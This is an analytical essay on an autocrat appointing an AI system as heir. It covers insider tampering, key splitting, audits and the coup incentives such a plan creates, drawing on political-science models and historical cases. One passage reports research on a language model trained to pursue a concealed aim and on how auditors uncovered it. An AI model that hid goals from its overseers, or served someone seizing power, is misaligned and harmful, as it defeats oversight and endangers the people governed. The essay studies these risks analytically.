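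Harari compares the AI itself to Sejanus, but a human controller is a closer match in some ways. We already know that people can want power. If all the ruler's intelligence reports pass through an AI system, whoever can edit its summaries can choose which generals look disloyal, and could get rivals arrested without giving an order.

The comparison fails in several ways. Sejanus commanded troops in the capital, which a data-centre manager does not. He was also so well known that cities put up statues of him, and in AD 31 he shared the consulship, Rome's highest regular office, with the emperor. His public standing made him more like a crown prince than a technician little known outside the data centre.

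Tiberius managed to remove Sejanus, the commander of his Guard. According to the historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia warned him about Sejanus in a letter, which a trusted slave carried to Capri. Tiberius secretly gave command of the Guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was executed the day it was read. To do this, Tiberius needed a source of information and a way to send orders that Sejanus didn't control. A ruler who received every report and sent every order through one AI network might have neither, which would put him in more danger than Tiberius was. He could avoid this fairly cheaply by keeping a few human informants and a courier.

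Replacing Sejanus with Macro did not make the post any safer. Tacitus writes that Macro had Tiberius smothered in AD 37, although other ancient writers tell the story differently. Sejanus's plans are also unclear, since nearly all the surviving accounts come from writers hostile to him.

### Splitting the keys

The simplest precaution is to let nobody control the AI heir alone. If the ruler kept the only key, nobody could activate the system after he died, so he has to entrust it to someone else, and he can divide it among several people. Since 1979 cryptographers have known how to split a digital key so that, for instance, any three of five holders can use it together but any two learn nothing about it.

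Suppose each key holder has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot during the ruler's life and a 20 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to use his key when the ruler dies. If the holders act independently, the risks are as follows.

| Arrangement | Enough holders join a plot | Too few holders act at the handover |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 20% |
| All of three holders | 0.1% | 49% |
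| Any two of three holders | 2.8% | 10% |
| Any three of five holders | 0.9% | 6% |

Requiring all the holders to agree nearly eliminates the risk of a plot, but the handover then succeeds only about half the time. Requiring three of five to agree makes a plot less likely and the handover more reliable than with a single holder, so dividing control does not always make the succession less certain.

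The holders would probably not act independently. Five men who share a secret and a grievance can talk to one another, and if two join a plot, a third may join because he expects it to succeed. At the handover, too, each will want to know what the others will do before he commits himself. Three of them can decide whether the AI heir takes power, so ambitious generals will court them while the ruler is still alive. The ruler has then created a small council of electors, which brings back much of the uncertainty that an heir was supposed to remove.

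Splitting the activation key also doesn't protect the system from tampering. If a developer altered the system before the ruler sealed it, five honest keyholders would still install the developer's government. The ruler would need a similar rule for changes to the system, such as requiring two separate teams to approve each update. After the Grok incident, xAI promised more checks to stop employees from changing the chatbot's instructions without review. Such checks make it harder for one person to act alone, but they also slow urgent repairs.

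Rotating the staff stops any one person from building a following around the system, but it also increases the number of people who understand how the system works. If ten sensitive posts change hands every two years, 100 people will have held them after 20 years, and some will remember enough to help a plotter. New staff are also more likely to make mistakes and less likely to notice that something has changed. The ruler can easily avoid provoking the people he rotates out by moving them to equally good jobs. Like an heir who can retire unharmed, they would then have less reason to act early, but this won't work for an autocrat who prefers to imprison people who know his secrets.

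Auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and some evidence suggests they would find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others could examine its internal workings and training data. The study tested one model with one planted aim, and the teams knew there was something to find. A developer who was hiding his work from the auditors would presumably make their job harder.

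Auditors with that much access would be well placed to become controllers themselves. The ruler would have to choose them for their competence, which returns him to the problem of the vizier. He could hire foreigners with no local following, but their government might then learn how his succession works. He could also set two teams to check each other and reward whichever finds a fault. A team that found no fault would then be tempted to invent one, as courtiers have often done against their rivals.

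None of these auditors would be independent in the usual sense either, because the ruler could dismiss them for an unwelcome report. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Harari's *Nexus*, a dictator could build institutions to regulate AI, but they might also limit his own power. An audit office strong enough to tell him that his chosen heir was unsafe might also defy him on other matters.

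### A rival without a title

Someone who controls the AI lacks the public recognition that draws followers to a crown prince. Officials have no reason to expect one another to support an engineer, and he can't openly promise them ministries because his claim to power is worthless once the ruler hears of it. This helps the ruler, and probably means a controller would seldom lead a coup on his own.

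An engineer who can make the AI heir endorse a claimant is more dangerous with a partner than alone. A general may have troops but no claim to the succession, and the engineer can give him one. The partnership suits them both until they win, when the general will wonder what else the engineer can make the AI do. If both foresee this, they may never trust each other enough to begin, but plotters with similar reasons for mistrust have often gone ahead.

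Secrecy helps the controller in another way. Zhou's ruler can see how strong his heir has become, but a controller's strength may come from a few altered instructions that nobody else has noticed. A ruler who can't tell when a controller has become too strong is likely to tolerate some dangerous people and punish some harmless ones.

With a crown prince, the ruler at least knew whom to watch. If he discovers that someone has altered his AI heir, he may have to choose among forty suspects, most of whom he needs to keep the system running. Punishing harmless people is dangerous because those he spares will see how he chose, and some may move against him before the next investigation.

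## Whether an AI heir would provoke a pre-emptive coup

Most generals and ministers will never deal directly with the ruler's AI system, but they may still have good reason to stop it from succeeding him. A pre-emptive coup is a seizure of power by insiders who expect to be weaker, or out of a job, if they wait. No ruler has yet named an AI heir, so the evidence comes from human heirs, purges of officers and the theory of war.

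### Why the elite might strike first

The argument has four steps:

1. Naming any heir tells everyone else that they will not rule next.
2. An AI heir does not age or retire, so naming one may close the office to every human for good.
3. If AI systems also do the work of soldiers and officials, the ruler no longer needs the elite, and its members lose the leverage that made him reward them.
4. The elite can see this coming while it still commands troops, so it has reason to act before the system is in place.

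Someone passed over for a human heir can still hope to rule. The heir may die first, as 22 Chinese crown princes did, or lose power quickly, as Hua Guofeng did. An AI heir removes most of that hope. But if Brownlee is right that insiders usually prefer their present status to a gamble on supreme power, only a few of them ever hoped to rule. The others, such as a minister of 60 who never expected to, would lose little to an AI heir.

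Nearly everyone loses leverage, but because of automation rather than the choice of heir. A ruler who automated his army and then named his son would frighten his generals just as much. An AI heir that had to govern through human officers would frighten them less, because they could refuse its orders, but it would also need them to take power. The less an heir depends on the elite, the more likely it is to take over, and the more reason the elite has to prevent it.

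*Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) analyses coups, purges and revolts with selectorate theory, which explains politics by how leaders use rewards to keep support. In this theory, the winning coalition is the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power, and the selectorate is the larger pool from which he could recruit its members. When the coalition is small and the selectorate is large, coalition members receive generous private rewards and would have little chance of keeping them under a new leader, so they tend to be loyal.

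Partial automation might therefore make some insiders more loyal. Suppose a ruler who chooses his supporters from a pool of 10,000 needs 30 instead of 300. If a rival took over and chose at random, each of the 30 would have a 0.3 percent chance of keeping his place, compared with 3 percent before. But this helps the ruler only if the 30 know who they are. Until he tells them, each of the 300 has a nine-in-ten chance of becoming unnecessary. If he eventually needs nobody, he has no reason to pay the 30 either.

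### A promise that the ruler cannot make binding

The ruler could promise to keep paying his generals after the machines arrive, but this creates a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break its promise and cannot bind itself now.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used this idea to explain why states fight when both would prefer a settlement. He compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace, even if each knows exactly what the other wants.

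Powell (2006) describes a more general version, in which two sides divide a stream of benefits. Neither can commit to future divisions, and each can use force, such as a coup, to secure a share, though force destroys some of the benefits. If power is about to shift far and fast enough, the side losing strength fights before it weakens.

Suppose, for illustration, that the elite acts as one person and receives 10 a year from the ruler. A coup would bring it 20 a year if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. With a 40 percent chance of success, a coup is worth 8 a year on average, so the elite stays loyal. Once the AI heir and its automated forces are in place, the chance of success falls to 5 percent and a coup is worth only 1. The ruler promises to keep paying 10, but he could then cut the payment to about 1 without giving the elite a reason to rebel. Expecting this cut, the elite stages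 a coup before the heir is in place, because 8 a year is better than about 1.

The ruler may be sincere. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point about a rising state that wants to guarantee its weaker neighbour's safety. The neighbour wants to accept, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state became dominant.

He might try to pay the elite in advance. Suppose the state yields 25 a year and a coup would permanently destroy a fifth of that, leaving 20 for the winner. Future payments again lose 5 percent of their value for each year of delay. A coup now is worth 8 a year to the elite, or 8 / 0.05 = 160 in total. After installation, the ruler would have a 95 percent chance of winning any fight, which is worth 19 a year to him. He would never accept less, so he can credibly promise the elite at most 6 a year. Even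 if he also gave it the entire 25 this year, the package would be worth only 25 + 0.95 × 120 = 139, less than the coup.

Powell's general condition for a fight gives the same answer:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

B is the value of everything the two sides could share from now on, and δ is the discount factor. M₁ is what the side gaining strength can secure by fighting, and M₂ is what the other side can. The left-hand side measures how much the ruler's power grows, and the right-hand side measures what both save by keeping the peace. In the example, 361 − 240 = 121 is greater than 500 − 400 = 100, so bargaining fails. The ruler's best offer falls short by the difference, 21. He could make it up from savings abroad, if he had any and handed them over first. If the elite expected only 1 a year afterwards, he would need 116, more than four years of the state's whole revenue.

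A ruler who expects a coup may drop the plan to install an AI heir. In the model from *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016), a ruler who can see how strong his elite is never weakens it so much that it rebels. The commitment problem may therefore lead to few coups, because few rulers dare to install an AI heir. A coup is more likely if one side misjudges the other.

In the same model, an elite that expects to become weaker for reasons outside the ruler's control also strikes at once, even if the ruler leaves it alone. Military AI that becomes cheaper every year could put generals in that position, even under a ruler who has never considered an AI heir. To prevent a coup, he would have to convince them that he would not use a technology that neighbouring states were buying.

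Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself. Even in July 1914, he writes, European leaders did not reason like gunslingers, and they had previously lived in peace with the same weapons. Rulers and generals also coexist for years although each could arrest the other. An AI heir matters because it would change the balance of power between them.

Foreign governments might have similar fears. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states that might attack a rival before it develops artificial superintelligence. A neighbour with that worry could find it easier to help the ruler's generals stage a coup than to attack.

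### How Mugabe lost power in 2017

Insiders moved against Robert Mugabe when he blocked their candidate from succeeding him. Mugabe had led Zimbabwe since 1980 and was 93 by 2017. According to Sharman, he kept himself safe by setting pairs of possible successors against each other and giving the vice presidency to the one less close to him. Joice Mujuru held that office from 2004 to 2014, and her rival was Mugabe's protégé, Emmerson Mnangagwa. Mugabe then replaced her with Mnangagwa and built up his wife, Grace, as the new rival.

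In November 2017 Robert Mugabe dismissed his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to clear the way for his wife, Grace, to succeed him. The army sided with Mnangagwa and took control of the capital about a week later. Mugabe resigned before the end of the month, and Mnangagwa became president.

While both factions could still hope to win the succession, each had a reason to wait for the elderly Robert Mugabe to die. Mnangagwa's dismissal removed that reason for his faction, which had the army's support. Sharman concludes that a coup was the only strategy Mnangagwa had left. The case supports the claim that excluding a faction can provoke a coup, but it is not evidence about automation, because Grace Mugabe would have needed soldiers as much as her husband did.

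Other rulers have excluded a powerful candidate and survived. In 2017 King Salman of Saudi Arabia replaced his nephew Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince with his own son, Mohammed bin Salman. The authorities arrested bin Nayef in March 2020 and charged him with treason. *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, notes that this secured the son's position without provoking other relatives to retaliate. It also warns that rivals who escape prison may return to trouble a leader. Mnangagwa had fled abroad, where Mugabe could not reach him.

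The risk of a coup depends partly on whether the ruler pushes a human aside to name an AI heir. If he does, the dismissed crown prince is in a position like Mnangagwa's. He has followers and a recent claim to power, but he can no longer expect to inherit it by waiting. If the ruler has never had a human heir, plotters must first agree on who would rule after their coup, and some of them might prefer the machine to another plotter.

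### Why plotters might fail to act together

The elite in the example is one person, but real plotters have to find each other. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, model a coup as a problem of coordination and separate its desirability from its feasibility. Anyone who joins gains *b* if the coup succeeds and loses *k* if it fails. He should join only if he thinks the chance of success is at least

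k / (b + k)

The coup succeeds if enough people join to overcome the regime's strength. Nobody knows that strength exactly, so each person relies on his own impression of it and on what he thinks others will do.

If a general would gain 10 from a successful coup and lose 30 from a failed one, he needs a 75 percent chance of success to join. The gain, *b*, includes only what he gets by taking part. An AI heir that threatened the whole elite would not by itself raise *b*, because if his colleagues stopped the AI without him, he would keep his leverage without any risk. As Tullock argued about revolutions, the plotters would have to offer him something that depended on his joining. If they promised him a ministry that doubled his gain to 20, he would still need a 60 percent chance.

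Surveillance makes a coup harder to plan and to carry out. Suppose that in the original example a failed coup costs the elite the equivalent of 5 a year, because the ruler imprisons the plotters. Once he has installed the AI, a coup is no longer worth attempting and he can stop paying the elite altogether. A coup before then is still worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5, so the elite strikes. If surveillance had already cut the chance of success to 15 percent, a coup would be worth −1.25 and the elite would submit, as it would at any chance below 20 percent.

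But installing the surveillance also shifts power towards the ruler. Generals who understand its purpose have a reason to stage a coup before it works. A ruler who already has a good secret police is therefore better placed than one who has to build one as part of the plan.

Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin report in *The Rush To Personalize* that about half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed. A 40 percent chance of success is therefore plausible for an attempt that gets under way. It may be too high for a plot that has only just begun, since the data on attempts leave out conspiracies that the police broke up before anyone acted.

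### Who might welcome an AI heir

Some insiders may fear one another more than they fear a machine. A general who expects a rival to inherit power and imprison him might prefer an heir with no grudge against him. With an AI heir, he also has less reason to desert the ruler when the ruler falls ill.

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, the ruler's health determines how much loyalty is worth. Let *h* be the probability that the ruler survives the coming period and *r* the probability that his successor keeps a given supporter. If an established ruler keeps all his supporters while he lives, a loyal supporter keeps his place with probability

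h + (1 − h)r

A new human leader needs only some of the available people, so *r* is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the pool. With a coalition of 300 and a pool of 10,000, *r* is 3 percent. The table compares this leader with two hypothetical AI heirs, one that would keep 90 percent of supporters and one that would keep none.

| Chance that the ruler survives | Unknown human successor | AI heir that keeps 90% | AI heir that keeps nobody |
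|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 52% | 95% | 50% |
| 10% | 13% | 91% | 10% |

An AI heir could be very valuable to an ailing ruler if the generals believed it would keep them in their posts. Even one that dismissed them all would hardly worsen their prospects, because an unknown human successor would probably dismiss them anyway.

Automation is more alarming to the ruler's supporters because it affects them while he is alive. If he no longer needs them, his survival does not guarantee their places. Suppose the ruler has a 95 percent chance of surviving, but automation makes him only 50 percent likely to keep each supporter if he does. Even with the more reassuring AI heir, a loyal general's chance of keeping his place falls from 99.5 to 52 percent.

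Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the theory with data on leaders' health, particularly chronic conditions such as cancer, which supporters were likely to notice. In autocracies, a leader was much more likely to be overthrown if he was expected to die soon. They cite the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 as sick rulers whose supporters stood aside during a revolt.

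The evidence is partly indirect because the study inferred what supporters knew from illnesses that came to light later. It also found that economic growth improved under sick leaders, which counts against the rival explanation that they fall because they govern badly. A ruler who first announces an AI heir when he is visibly ill therefore does so when his supporters' loyalty is weakest, and he has little time to show them how the heir would treat them.

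Doubt about the ruler's intentions can cost him money even if nobody rebels. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) extends an earlier version of selectorate theory to cover insiders who are unsure whether their present ruler will keep them. If they trust him no more than they trust a challenger, he has to match the challenger's best offer, which leaves him nothing to spend as he likes. A ruler who wants to spend less on loyalty would do better to tell his generals early which of them the AI will still need.

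### Installing the system secretly or slowly

The ruler might hope to avoid a confrontation by telling nobody. He could hardly hide new data centres, but he might say they were for tax records or air defence. The elite may still suspect the truth. Suppose that in the original example it believes there is a probability *q*, each year, that the system will quietly come into operation and reduce its income to 1 a year. The value of staying loyal is then

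V = 10 + 0.95 × [(1 − q)V + 20q]

Staying loyal is worth 200 to the elite if it suspects nothing, but only 112 if it sees a 5 percent risk each year. Since a coup is worth 160, the elite stages one once it sees a yearly risk above about 1.5 percent. Raising the elite's pay from 10 to 15 would lift that threshold to about 5.3 percent. A secret heir also cannot reassure the elite.

Openly introducing the system by stages can also prevent a coup, but it takes time. In the example, if the elite's chance of success is *p* this year and *p*′ next year, it will accept a payment *x* as long as

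x + 0.95 × 400p′ ≥ 400p

The left-hand side is the elite's pay this year plus the present value of its weaker threat next year, and the right-hand side is the value of a coup now. The table shows how long the ruler would take to reduce the chance from 40 to 5 percent by going as fast as the elite would tolerate.

| Yearly payment during the change | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 30 years |
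| 15 | About 14 years |
| 20 | About 9 years |
| 25 (all the state's revenue) | About 7 years |

Real generals may be more patient than this, because many of them will retire within ten years. A ruler could let them leave with good pensions and automate their posts instead of replacing them. But he would have to start early and avoid any large step, and some steps, such as letting the system give orders directly to troops, may be hard to divide.

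Officers would probably notice what the ruler was doing. Timoneda and colleagues point out that many of the ways dictators concentrate power, such as appointing loyalists and creating paramilitary units, are highly visible to the elite. Visible changes don't necessarily cause a coup if each is small enough or the ruler compensates those who lose from it.

### Waiting until the elite is weak

A ruler could also wait for a time when his generals have little chance of overthrowing him. Sudduth's model explains why this might work. The elite has a probability *p*₁ of succeeding in a coup now, and would have a probability *p*₂ later if the ruler left it alone. By removing rivals, he can reduce the later probability to *p*₂ / (1 + *c*), where *c* measures how far he goes. The elite tolerates this up to

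c = p₂/p₁ − 1

If the elite's chance of a successful coup is 10 percent now and would recover to 40 percent, *c* can be as high as 3, which holds the later chance at 10 percent. The ruler can therefore make the elite's temporary weakness permanent, but he cannot weaken it further without provoking a coup. An AI system that would cut the elite's chance from 10 percent now to 5 percent later would provoke one.

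That result assumes that a failed coup leaves the plotters with nothing, rather than in prison or dead. With the heavier penalty from the surveillance example, an elite with a 10 percent chance of success would submit. A moment when the elite is weak therefore helps the ruler more if he is known to punish failed plotters severely.

Several rulers have moved against a commander at the wrong time, while the army still obeyed him. Sudduth describes how Milton Obote of Uganda tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who kept the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Nawaz Sharif, an elected prime minister, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters arrested Sharif within 17 hours.

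To test the model, Sudduth collected data on military purges by 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Leaders who had taken power in a coup were unusually safe from another one at first, probably because other officers had seen how much support they had. They were also more likely than other leaders to purge the army in those early years. Across all leaders, purges were more likely when the estimated risk of a successful coup was low by that country's standards, and purges at those times tended to reach higher ranks.

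This agrees with Sharman's finding that autocracies tend to have vice presidents when coups are unlikely. But Sudduth's estimates of coup risk depend partly on how a leader took power and how long he had ruled, so the general result is not fully independent of the one about new leaders. The data also come largely from news reports, which may omit quiet dismissals or give the wrong reason for them.

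A failed coup can give a ruler the same opportunity years into his reign. Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that large, rapid increases in a dictator's personal power often followed failed coups. The ruler learns which officers are disloyal, and others become less willing to try. After officers failed to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi of Libya in 1975, he cut his ruling council from 12 members to five and abolished it two years later.

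Generals who try to stop an AI heir and fail might speed up its installation. Cautious officers therefore have a reason to restrain reckless ones, since the ruler may use a failed attempt against all of them.

A ruler can sometimes purge most of the top generals without provoking a coup, as Xi Jinping has done in China. Since 2022 he has removed five of the six generals on the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, according to *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth, 2026). The fifth, Zhang Youxia, came under investigation in January 2026. Purged officers lose contact with colleagues and the power to reward subordinates, which makes it harder for them to organise resistance. According to Sudduth, a military purge in the previous three years reduces the likelihood of a leader's removal by nearly 13 percent.

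This reduction is modest, and it may partly reflect that leaders who dare to purge are already secure. Purges also weaken an army in war by removing experienced officers, so a ruler with dangerous neighbours might need to keep the generals who could stop his AI heir.

### What makes a coup more or less likely

A coup is most likely when the elite expects a large and sudden loss, still commands the troops and has a leader ready to take over. An ailing ruler who dismissed a popular crown prince and announced that an AI would control the army from next spring would create all three conditions. A coup would be even more likely if he had no savings to compensate his generals.

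A pre-emptive coup is least likely when the change is slow and the generals have little chance of success. A healthy ruler who has recently defeated a coup, and has no human heir to push aside, could automate one task at a time and pay officers well to retire. He could also leave some people with leverage, for example by letting only human officers release ammunition. That would make his promises to them more believable, but after his death they could use that leverage against the AI heir.

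The risk of a coup also depends heavily on whether the elite thinks the system will work. Generals who expect it to fail can wait for the ruler to die and then ignore it, as Uzbekistan's elite ignored the constitutional successor in 2016. In the original example, suppose the elite expects to keep receiving 10 a year if the AI fails and 1 if it works. A coup is then the better choice only if the elite puts the AI's chance of working above about 22 percent. Most generals would probably put it well below that today. They might change their minds after an exercise in which automated units obeyed the system instead of their commander.
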